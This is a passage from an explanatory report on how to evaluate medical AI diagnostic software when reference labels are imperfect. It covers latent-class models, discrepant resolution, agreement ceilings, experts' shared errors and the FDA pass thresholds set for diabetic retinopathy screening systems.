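This can change which systems pass. Huh and colleagues also scored a commercial AI system on their 100 X-rays. Against the tissue results and CT scans, it had a sensitivity of 82.6% and a specificity of 100%. Against the majority vote of seven radiologists, the same answers gave a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 85.5%. When the AI found a cancer that the panel had missed, its correct answer counted as a false alarm. When both missed the same cancer, the AI's miss counted as a correct negative. The system would have passed a 90% sensitivity threshold only against the radiologists' labels, and a 90% specificity threshold only against the tissue results and CT scans.

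Dental images can miss an especially large share of disease. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews research on inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, which dentists usually look for on X-rays. In a study of 86 roots from human cadavers, experts reading a single digital X-ray detected 27% of the disease that tissue examination confirmed. They detected 38% with additional views from other angles, and 89% on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional dental scan. In a related analysis, the figure for a single X-ray on film was 16%. In living patients, whose tissue researchers can rarely examine, ordinary close-up X-rays showed 55% of the disease visible on CT.

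The review then examined 44 studies of AI systems for this task. In 33, the reference standard was an expert's reading of the same image that the AI had received, and in one the source of the labels was unclear. Only six studies used independent evidence of whether the disease was present at the time, five from CT and one from tissue. Two others used the outcome of treatment years later. That outcome is independent of the image, but it tests whether the AI can predict healing rather than detect disease.

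Alkhattab and Bokhary estimate what a score against such labels might mean. Suppose an AI learns to copy its human labellers, so that it depends on the disease only through what they would have written. Then:

true sensitivity = reported sensitivity × experts' sensitivity + (1 − reported specificity) × (1 − experts' sensitivity)

If an AI has a reported sensitivity of 90% and a reported specificity of 98%, and the experts see 27% of the disease, the estimated share of all disease that the AI detects is 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%. The true share would be higher if the AI notices disease that dentists overlook, and slightly lower if it misses everything they miss. A study that uses only the dentists' labels cannot show whether the AI detects disease they missed.

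One family of commercial software has been tested both ways. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people's readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% against CT scans that two specialists had read without seeing the X-rays. The first test covered 60 teeth and the second 339 teeth from different patients, so the reference standard may not explain the whole difference. Dentists in the second test reached 65.3%, so the software was missing disease that people could find, despite its high score in the first test.

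Hiding the AI's output from the experts would not have solved this, because both relied on the same incomplete image. Labels from that image can support only a modest claim, for example that the software marks the dark areas a dentist would mark.

Independent evidence is expensive and sometimes risky to collect, and doctors seldom take tissue from people who seem healthy. If the hospital sent a specialist only the 217 patients whom the majority would refer, the specialist would confirm that 194 of them needed the referral. Nobody would find the six whom the majority missed, so the panel would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. When checking everyone is impractical, the FDA suggests checking a random subset and using formulas that correct for the patients left out. Restricting the test to patients who already have a tissue diagnosis is easier, but they may differ from the patients the software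 will be used on.

The evidence can also be wrong. Even CT missed about a tenth of the disease in the cadaver study, and pathologists often contradict themselves on difficult breast biopsies. Later outcomes can also mislead, because a patient can fall ill or recover after the photograph was taken.

### Estimating the experts' accuracy and the truth together

When no independent evidence exists, the hospital can use a statistical model to weigh the experts' votes. If it knew the right labels, it could calculate each expert's accuracy, and if it knew each expert's accuracy, it could work out the most probable labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both by starting with a guess and alternating between the two calculations. In their data, according to R Documentation's *anesthesia* page, five anaesthetists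 judged the health of 45 patients before surgery from a standard form, and one of the anaesthetists did so three times.

The yes-or-no version below follows *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010). Three experts, A, B and C, have labelled ten photographs. The starting guess for each photograph is the share of experts who would refer the patient.

| Photographs | A | B | C | Starting probability that the patient needs a specialist | Probability after one round |
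|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Refer | Refer | Refer | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Refer | Refer | Do not refer | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 6 | Refer | Do not refer | Refer | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7 | Do not refer | Do not refer | Refer | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | Do not refer | Do not refer | Do not refer | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In the first half of the round, the algorithm estimates each expert's sensitivity and specificity. The starting probabilities add up to 5, so the estimated number of patients who need a specialist is five out of ten. Expert A would refer photographs 1 to 6, whose probabilities add up to 4.67, so A's estimated sensitivity is 4.67 / 5, or 0.93. For specificity, the algorithm takes the photographs A would not refer, 7 to 10, and adds up 1 minus each probability. The total is 3.67, so A's estimated specificity is 3.67 / 5, or 0.73. B's estimated sensitivity and specificity are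 both 0.80. C has an estimated specificity of 0.80 but a sensitivity of only 0.60.

The second half uses those figures to revise the labels. On photograph 6, A and C would refer the patient and B would not. If the patient needs a specialist, the probability of those three votes is 0.93 × 0.20 × 0.60, or 0.112. If the patient is healthy, it is 0.27 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.043. Since the algorithm currently assumes that half the patients need a specialist, the new probability that this patient needs one is 0.112 / (0.112 + 0.043), or 0.72.

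Photographs 3 to 6 each had two votes for referral, so a majority vote would treat them alike. The algorithm gives photographs 3, 4 and 5 a higher probability of needing referral than photograph 6, because their dissenter is C, who seems to miss a lot of disease. It then repeats both halves of the round with the new probabilities until the figures stop changing. Raykar and colleagues recommend running it from several starting guesses, since it can settle on a solution that is not the best.

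Researchers still use the method, including on AI systems. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted it to an AI model that had to name the organ in images of tissue. Without access to the correct labels, the algorithm identified the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle.

Weighting the experts helps most when a few good ones are outnumbered. Raykar and colleagues simulated one good radiologist and seven poor ones, and measured how often the combined labels ranked a random cancer above a random harmless growth. Their weighting algorithm did so 96.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% for majority voting. But they had generated the errors according to the algorithm's own assumptions. On breast scans labelled by four real radiologists, with biopsies as the standard, the algorithm scored 94.4% and majority voting 93.7%.

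*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solves a related problem, where only two tests or two experts are available. Two experts who label photographs from one clinic produce four counts: both refer, only the first does, only the second does, and neither does. Because the counts must add up to the known total, only three can vary freely. But there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of patients who are ill), so the equations have no unique solution. A second clinic with a different share of ill patients supplies three more numbers and adds only one unknown, which makes six of each. This works only if each expert is equally accurate in both clinics, which may not be true if one clinic sees more advanced disease.

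Both methods normally assume that the experts' errors are independent, which Raykar and colleagues concede is not true in general. Suppose that A and B trained under the same teacher and always give the same label, right or wrong. Under the assumption of independence, perfect agreement is possible only if neither ever makes a mistake, so the model will treat their shared errors as the truth and blame C for disagreeing. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how such dependence distorts the estimates. ("Latent class" is the general name for models in which the true label is hidden.)

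With three experts and yes-or-no labels, the model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven independent numbers. The model therefore usually fits perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that its assumptions are right. Adding experts helps, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of sensitivity. It advises developers who use these models to report the results under a range of assumptions.

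In the study by Huh and colleagues, a latent-class model of all ten radiologists' labels matched the tissue results more closely than any other expert standard. It detected 72.6% of the cancers and raised no false alarms. Latent-class models work well for combining votes when experts differ in skill, but they can't detect a cancer that no expert reported.

### Discrepant resolution

An evaluator who suspects mistakes in the reference standard may want to re-examine only the cases where it differs from the AI. This practice, called discrepant resolution, biases the result in the AI's favour, even though it seems like a sensible use of limited time.

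The FDA illustrates this with the 220 people of its earlier example, 51 of whom have the condition. This time the developer compares the new test with an imperfect method:

| New test | Imperfect method | People | Of whom have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The developer sees the first three columns but not the last. Discrepant resolution then goes as follows:

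1. The two methods agree on 211 of the 220 people, or 95.9%. The new test is positive for 40 of the 44 people whom the imperfect method calls positive, or 90.9%.
2. The developer re-examines the nine disputed cases with a perfect method. The new test was right in eight of them.
3. The developer corrects the reference label in those eight cases and leaves the other 212 labels alone.
4. The new test now agrees with the corrected labels on 219 of 220 people, or 99.5%, and is positive for 45 of 46 supposedly ill people, or 97.8%.

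The test's true sensitivity is 44 out of 51, or 86.3%. Every label the developer changed went from wrong to right, yet the estimate moved further from the truth. This happened because nobody re-examined the seven people on whom both methods were wrong, including six with the condition whom both missed. Re-examining only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse, so agreement can only rise or stay the same. Even settling the nine cases by coin flip would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

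Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, used this design to evaluate commercial software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They ran it on the scans of 3,316 patients and compared its answers with the original radiology reports. Both were positive for 633 patients and negative for 2,588, and the researchers accepted those answers as correct. A chest radiologist and another doctor independently reviewed the remaining 95 scans, with a third specialist to settle any disagreements. All three could see the software's answer and the original report.

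By this standard, 717 patients had an embolism. The software had missed 23 of them and the radiologists 60, for sensitivities of 96.8% and 91.6%. (The published errors, including false alarms, add up to 94, one fewer than the number of disputed scans.)

The researchers acknowledge that they did not re-examine the scans on which the software and the radiologists agreed, but argue that mistakes common to both would not have affected the comparison. This is largely true of which did better, provided that the reviewers were right about the disputed scans. But shared mistakes would still change the percentages. If the software and the radiologists had both missed an embolism in 1% of the 2,588 patients whom they called negative, there would be 26 more patients with the condition. The software's sensitivity would fall to 694 out of 743, or 93.4%, and the radiologists' to 88.4%. The software would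 still be ahead, but it would now fail a pass threshold of 95%.

The remedy is to re-examine a random sample of the agreements as well. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues could have added, say, 300 of the double negatives and 100 of the double positives to the 95 disputed scans and shuffled them together. The reviewers should not have known the software's result, the first radiologist's reading, or which scans were in dispute. If they had found emboli in three of the 300 double negatives, the best estimate for all 2,588 would have been 1%, or about 26 patients. Finding none would have been reassuring, but a sample of 300 could not have ruled out a rate of about 1%.

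Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out the calculation. The evaluator sorts the cases into the four combinations of answers, re-examines a random sample from each, and multiplies the share found to be ill by the size of the whole group. Their invented example has 3,000 samples:

| New test | Imperfect method | Samples | Share ill among 200 re-examined | Estimated number ill |
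|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test is positive for 1,950 of the estimated 2,040 samples with the disease, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Using the imperfect method alone as the reference would have given 90%, and correcting only the disputed cases would have given 98.6%, which is too high but closer to the truth. In the FDA's example, the uncorrected figure was closer. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that neither shortcut is consistently less biased, and an evaluator who has not checked any of the undisputed cases cannot tell which one is less biased in their own study.

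Sampling also saves work. Hawkins and colleagues needed 800 re-examinations, whereas checking the new test directly would have taken about 1,450 for the same precision. Their calculation assumes that the second examination is always right. If the hospital's second examination is another expert looking at the same photograph, a blind random sample will remove the bias towards the AI and catch many individual mistakes, but errors that all the experts share will remain. The hospital therefore needs evidence from outside the photograph for at least some of the sampled patients.

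## How agreement scores behave when the AI is better than its graders

For most photographs, the hospital will have only its experts' labels to score the software against. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the experts, each of the experts' mistakes lowers its score. The hospital can calculate the size of this effect and estimate the software's true accuracy, as long as the experts and the software err independently. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, this calculation can rank a flawed system above a perfect one.

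### The agreement ceiling for yes-or-no labels

Suppose an expert is right on a share p of the cases and a model on a share q. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then:

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Two experts who are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of cases (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). A model that is right 95% of the time agrees with one of these experts on 81.5% of cases. Even a perfect model agrees on only 85%, which is the agreement ceiling.

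The formula can also be written as (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × q, which shows how much agreement rises as the model becomes more accurate. When p is 0.85, each extra point of model accuracy adds only 0.7 points of agreement. The last column of the table uses the majority vote of three such experts, which is right 93.9% of the time.

| Model's true accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 cases | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with the majority of three |
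|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 150 | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 78.0% | 85.1% |
| 95% | 50 | 81.5% | 89.5% |
| 98% | 20 | 83.6% | 92.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 84.3% | 93.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 85.0% | 93.9% |

A developer who improves a model from 98% to 99% has halved its mistakes, but its agreement with one expert rises by only 0.7 points. A test of 1,000 cases could easily miss this improvement, because chance can move a score in this range by about 2.3 points either way. With weaker experts, the scores are even closer together. If the experts are right 60% of the time, a perfect model scores 60% and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 56%.

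Developers can also estimate the ceiling by checking a sample of the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a data set for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. A listener checked 197 clips, and the results implied that 97.1% of the labels were right. A model could score much higher than that only by repeating labelling mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were not limiting its score. The check was also fallible, because three of the listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

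### Working back from agreement to accuracy

The hospital does not know p, but it can measure how often two experts agree. If they are equally accurate, this agreement rate, a, equals p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The hospital then measures how often the model agrees with an expert, m, and solves the first formula for q:

q = (m − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If two experts agree on 74.5% of cases (a = 0.745), each has an estimated accuracy of 85% (p = 0.85), and a model that agrees with one of them on 81.5% of cases has an estimated accuracy of 95%. Pairs of the hospital's experts agree on 82% of photographs, which implies that each expert is right on 90%. Software that agrees with one of them on 88% of photographs would have an estimated accuracy of 97.5%.

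These estimates rest on several assumptions:

- The experts' errors are independent of one another and of the model's.
- The experts are equally accurate, and each is right more than half the time. (With three experts, the hospital can drop the assumption of equal accuracy, because the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to solve for three different accuracies.)
- No case is harder than another. If some cases are hard for everyone, errors will cluster on them and will not be independent.
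- Experts and model are as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones. Otherwise the hospital needs separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.
- Each case has one right answer out of two. With more options, two graders can both be wrong and still disagree.

The formulas also magnify sampling error. Suppose the hospital measured the 74.5% agreement on only 200 cases. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 81%, so the experts' accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 89%. For a model that agrees with an expert on 81.5% of cases, the estimated accuracy would then range from 90% to an impossible 102%.

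Medical researchers use similar corrections when they know the reference standard's error rates from earlier studies. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, re-analysed a study of 261 people with HIV. The study compared a test of cell samples, which looks for precancerous changes in the anus, with a biopsy. Each method was positive for 62 people, and both were positive for 40, so the cell test's apparent sensitivity was 40 / 62, or 65%. But an earlier study had put the biopsy's own sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. The correction uses the 22 people who were positive only on the cell test:

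corrected sensitivity = (62 × 0.91 − 22) / (62 − 261 × 0.09) = 0.89

The cell test would therefore fail an 80% sensitivity threshold before the correction and pass it afterwards. The correction assumes that the two methods err independently, but both might miss a small lesion. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the correction was accurate when errors were independent and failed when they were clearly correlated. It could also produce impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the condition.

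The correction also depends on the accuracy of the reference standard, which evaluators often have to guess. In *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, Omurtag and Fenton (2012) developed a method that estimates how reliable readers are from how much they agree. They applied it to recordings of brain activity from emergency patients, which specialists read once with the patients' medical information and again without it. The estimated specificity of the test without that information ranged from 64% to 81%, depending on the assumed accuracy of the original test, and reporting a single corrected figure would hide that range.

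### The ceiling for grades

When experts give grades, evaluators often report the correlation between the model's grades and an expert's. The standard model treats an expert's grade as a true score plus random error. The single-expert ICC estimates reliability, the true scores' share of the variation in grades. A perfect model would predict the true scores exactly, but the expert's random error would still limit the correlation:

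highest possible correlation with one expert = √reliability

This follows from the definition of correlation. Because the error is unrelated to the true score, the covariance between grade and true score is the variance of the true score. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the ratio of the true score's standard deviation to the grade's, which is the square root of the reliability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described how measurement error weakens correlations, an effect known as attenuation.

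The psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies had a pooled single-expert ICC of 0.269. A perfect automatic grader could therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.52 with one psychiatrist and 0.72 with the average of all three. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, the ceiling for one psychiatrist would be only 0.29. If these estimates are right, a company that required a correlation of 0.6 with one psychiatrist would reject even a perfect grader.

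*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows why the agreement between two human graders, which researchers often treat as the most a model can achieve, is too low a limit. Random errors by both graders lower their agreement with each other, whereas a perfect model would add no errors of its own when compared with a grader. The model is also usually compared with the average of two graders' scores, which is less noisy than either grader's score.

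Uto calculates a second benchmark for a model exactly as accurate as one human grader. It is the square root of the product of a single grader's reliability and the reliability of the graders' average. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, one grader's reliability is about 0.50 and that of the average of two is about 0.67, so the benchmark is √(0.50 × 0.67), or 0.58. The ceiling is √0.67, or 0.82. The table gives these figures for ELLIPSE and for ASAP, another collection of essays. The scores are a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements most heavily, and Uto shows that the same ceilings apply to it approximately.

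| Essays | Two human graders | Model as accurate as one grader | Perfect model | Strongest model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.685 |

On both collections, the strongest model scores above the single-grader benchmark but well below the ceiling. The comparison is approximate because the model's developers used slightly different data or target grades. A developer who took the agreement between two humans as the ceiling would have stopped improving the model too early.

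As a panel grows, the gap widens between a single grader's correlation with the panel's average and the highest correlation a model could reach. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained graders judged the fluency of 140 recordings of people speaking a second language. The average of so many grades is very stable, so a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it. A single trained grader reached about 0.62. A pass threshold of 0.7 looks low beside 0.99, but it would require a model to do much better than a single trained grader.

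Evaluators can also estimate how well a model's scores correlate with the true scores by dividing the model's correlation with an expert by the ceiling. An automatic grader that correlates at 0.40 with one psychiatrist would have an estimated correlation of 0.40 / 0.52, or 0.77, with the true scores. This correction is risky when reliability is low or uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language-model judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The averages had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. But the confidence interval for the underlying data corresponds to ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40, so the corrected correlation could vary almost threefold.

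*Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) offers a more cautious way to calculate uncertainty in small samples, where the usual methods are unreliable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting a correlation only if the data show that both measurements have some reliability. The evaluator then divides by the upper end of the confidence interval for each reliability, so that any mistake tends to make the correction too small.

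Repeating the whole grading exercise is a useful way to check the ceiling. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling when raters disagree more on some items than others, and shows that the square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two rounds of ratings. If two rounds correlate at 0.64, the ceiling should be 0.80.

In all these methods, the "true score" is only the average grade that the whole population of experts would give, so if most experts are too lenient about the same kind of reply, the true score is too lenient as well.

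### When the experts share a mistake

Suppose all the experts learned the same mistaken rule, which gives the wrong answer on 10% of cases. Each expert also has an independent 5% chance of departing from the rule on any case. Two experts agree when both follow the rule or both depart from it, which happens on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. Suppose also that one model always follows the rule and another is always right.

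| | True accuracy | Agreement with one expert | Accuracy estimated by the correction formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Model that copies the shared view | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 86% | 90% |

The perfect model agrees with an expert on 95% of the cases where the shared view is right and 5% of those where it is wrong, or 86% overall. With a pass threshold of 90% agreement, the copy passes and the perfect model fails. The correction formula has the same problem because it treats the experts' high agreement as high accuracy. It gives an estimated error rate of zero for the copy and one in ten for the perfect model.

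Adding experts makes the result worse. Against the majority vote of three, the copy scores 99.3% and the perfect model 89.4%. Experts who were each right 95% of the time and erred independently would produce the same pattern of agreement, so even fitting a latent-class model would not distinguish the two situations. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a better scan or a proof that the answer key is wrong.

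In this example, the copy is more accurate than any single expert because it avoids their individual mistakes, so a hospital could reasonably prefer it to a single expert. But a hospital that relied on the agreement score would also prefer the copy to a system that never misses a patient.

Training on experts' labels tends to produce this kind of copy. Uto notes that a model trained to minimise its average squared error learns to predict the average grade. Averaging largely cancels the experts' independent mistakes but keeps the ones they share. Uto also warns that shared biases can make the real ceiling lower than the one the formula gives.

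Even partly overlapping errors can change a verdict. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example of a test that detects 80% of ill patients, scored against a reference test that detects half of them. If the two tests err independently, the new test's apparent sensitivity matches its true value of 80%. If their results among ill patients have a correlation of 0.4, its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, and the test would pass a 90% threshold that it should fail.

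Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a more extreme case, with a classifier no better than a coin toss. The reference labels were wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also got wrong. The classifier was right on half the cases and shared the reference's mistake on another 30%, so the two agreed on 80%. Independent errors in the reference usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. An evaluator who does not know which kind of error predominates cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low.

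### When a model agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Developers sometimes argue that a model must be better than the experts if it agrees with them more than they agree with each other. This is correct under the assumptions of the first formula. If experts are equally accurate, are right more than half the time and make independent errors, a model can agree with them more than another expert does only if it is right more often.

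A model and the experts it is compared with must be scored against the same kind of reference. Experts who are right 85% of the time agree with one another on 74.5% of cases. A model that is right only 80% of the time agrees with the majority vote of three such experts on 76.4%. The model appears to beat the experts because the majority vote is more accurate than a single expert. A fair comparison would score the model and an expert from outside the panel against the same vote.

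A model can also agree with experts more than they agree with each other simply by being consistent. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*) simulated two people whose yes-or-no labels followed the same pattern but were partly random. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels and tested it on 100 new cases. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 score was 0.67 against the two people, who averaged 0.58 against each other. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. The model had learned the underlying pattern and applied it without the randomness. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

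The simulated model's lead grew when one person was stricter than the other. It learned a standard between the two, so it agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. If a hospital's experts disagree about which patients to refer, a model that compromises between them will have the best agreement score whether or not the compromise is correct. The simulated model lost its lead when the people labelled consistently and relied heavily on information the model did not have.

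When the same cases are hard for every expert, a less accurate model can get a higher agreement score. Suppose experts are always right on 90% of cases and each has a 40% chance of being right on each of the rest. Their accuracy is 94%, and two experts agree on 95.2% of cases. A model that always gives the answer most experts give is wrong on every hard case, so its accuracy is only 90%. But it agrees with an expert on 96% of cases, more than another expert would.

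Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a stricter test that tolerates some shared error. For equally accurate experts, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how often pairs of experts agree. If one expert being right makes another at least as likely as usual to be right, the experts' accuracy can be no higher than the square root of this rate.
2. Measure how often the model agrees with the experts' combined label. The model's accuracy is at least this high, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the same mistake.
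3. If the lower limit for the model exceeds the upper limit for the experts, the model is better, subject to sampling error.

If experts agree with each other on 74.5% of cases, the upper limit on their average accuracy is √0.745, or 86.3%. A model that is right 95% of the time agrees with the majority of three experts on 89.5% of cases, which is above the limit, so it passes this test. Its agreement with a single expert would be only 81.5%, which is below the limit, so that comparison would be inconclusive.

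The test depends on the condition in the second step, which a model that learned the experts' shared mistakes would violate. In the last example, a large enough panel would almost always vote for the popular answer. The inferior model would then agree with the panel nearly 100% of the time, above the experts' upper limit of 97.6%, and would wrongly pass the test for superiority.

Xu and colleagues checked the conditions on two tasks with known answers, in which people and image models identified the most common colour or shape in a picture. The conditions held, but the image models had trained on computer-generated pictures with known contents, so they had little opportunity to learn the human graders' mistakes. The researchers then applied the test to language tasks without known answers. On a data set of 10,000 sentence pairs, the best model agreed with the combined human labels on 91.9%,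 compared with a conservative upper limit of 90.4% for the average human. They reported over 99.9% confidence that the model was better, but that figure accounts only for sampling error. They advise collecting a small set of true labels where possible to check the conditions.

### Expected accuracy and the 80% rule

In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (January 2026) estimate what score an expert should expect against a divided panel. They assume that the reference standard is the majority label, that experts answer independently, and that an expert matches the majority as often as the panel members did. If three out of five experts chose the majority label on every case, another expert would have an expected accuracy of 60% and about a 2 in 100,000 chance of matching at least 80 out of 100 labels. With 90% agreement, that chance would be 99%.

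For a mixture of cases, expected accuracy is the average share of experts who voted for the majority label. The hospital's three experts are unanimous on 730 photographs and split two to one on 270, which gives (730 × 1 + 270 × 2/3) / 1,000, or 91%. A fourth expert of the same skill would score lower, about 88%, because a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the next expert will agree. A perfect model would score about 97%. Expected accuracy is a rough estimate of how a typical expert would score, and a better system can exceed it.

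Elangovan and colleagues argue that chance could explain results like Richie's, in which a model exceeds the agreement between human graders, because scores on 100 uncertain cases vary widely. Chance is unlikely to explain Richie's simulation, since the model's lead persisted on average over 100 repetitions. But they are right that on a single test, skilled and unskilled graders get similar scores when experts are nearly evenly split.

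They therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases with high and low expert agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%. To show the difference this makes, they tested AI models on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and three others served as the human comparison. The table shows F1 scores for Google's Gemini 3 and the average F1 scores for those three radiologists.

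| Finding | Reference panel | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, such as tubes | All | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| | Split three to two | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| | Unanimous | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Enlarged heart | All | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Split three to two | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| | Unanimous | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

For enlarged hearts, the model scored almost as well as the radiologists overall, but there was a large gap on the unanimous cases. Only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. The result for medical devices is more reliable, because about 158 of the 345 unanimous X-rays showed a device. When the panel split three to two, the model scored slightly higher than the radiologists on both findings.

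Their analysis of about 200,000 German mammograms is weaker evidence. The data included no additional doctor to compare with the AI, so the researchers simulated one by randomly choosing one of the opinions behind the reference label. Whenever the two original doctors agreed, this simulated doctor was bound to score 100%.

The 80% figure is a rule of thumb. In support of it, Elangovan and colleagues say that someone guessing at random on 30 yes-or-no cases has a 2% chance of scoring at least 80%. Their formula gives about 0.07%, and 2% is the chance of scoring at least 70%. An overall score above 80% can also hide poor performance on a rare condition. On the unanimous X-rays for enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 had 91% accuracy but an F1 score of 0.35. The hospital should separate the results whatever the overall score, because doing so takes almost no extra work once it has several labels per photograph.

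Separating the results does not expose mistakes that all the experts share, so the photographs that the hospital checks against outside evidence should include some on which every expert agreed.

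## Choosing the level: fixed floors, human baselines and the cost of errors

Once the hospital has a reference standard, it still has to decide what score is good enough. It can set a fixed floor, a minimum score that does not depend on how well experts do. It can require the software to match experts on the same photographs. Or it can work out which errors do the most harm and choose the reader that causes the least harm. The same software can pass under one of these methods and fail under another.

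### The floors for IDx-DR

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. IDx-DR checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, so that primary care staff can refer patients with more than a mild case to a specialist. Its main trial had floors of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

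In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took a second set for the reference standard, covering more than twice as much of the retina and showing depth. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the second set by majority vote without seeing the AI's answers. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the AI found 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%).

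The reference standard probably made the floor harder to reach. An almost identical version of the AI had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set whose labels came from the same pictures the AI received. The software would have passed a 90% floor in the laboratory but failed it in the clinic. Abràmoff and colleagues give the better reference photographs as one likely reason for the lower sensitivity in the clinic, along with the novices' poorer pictures and a more ordinary mix of patients.

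The FDA's decision, which Innolitics reproduces, attributes the floors to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". The number of patients a company expects to recruit has no bearing on how many missed cases are tolerable. The statistical test was also easier to pass than the floors suggest, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity began at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could have been below 85%.

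A floor also needs a rule for patients who get no result. The AI rejected the pictures of 33 participants as too poor to read, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues left all 33 out of the main calculation. Sensitivity would be 83.2% (173 out of 208), which is below the floor, if those ten counted as missed, and 88.0% if they counted as found. Counting them as found is reasonable only if clinics follow the instructions to retest or refer anyone without a result.

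### Floors in later FDA decisions

Developers of other software for the same task have chosen different floors. AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph per eye, had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, so it could miss more patients than IDx-DR but had to raise fewer false alarms. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the developer, report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that it reached 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity in the first of three trials. The sensitivity figure is based on only 57 patients with the disease. They call 90% the "meaningful threshold" for such software, which is eight percentage points above the developer's goal for sensitivity.

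A device can miss a floor and still be cleared. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS even though its specificity with two photographs per eye was slightly below the goal. According to Innolitics, the argument in the device's FDA summary was that this created no risk, because sensitivity was high and the software would not miss patients with the disease.

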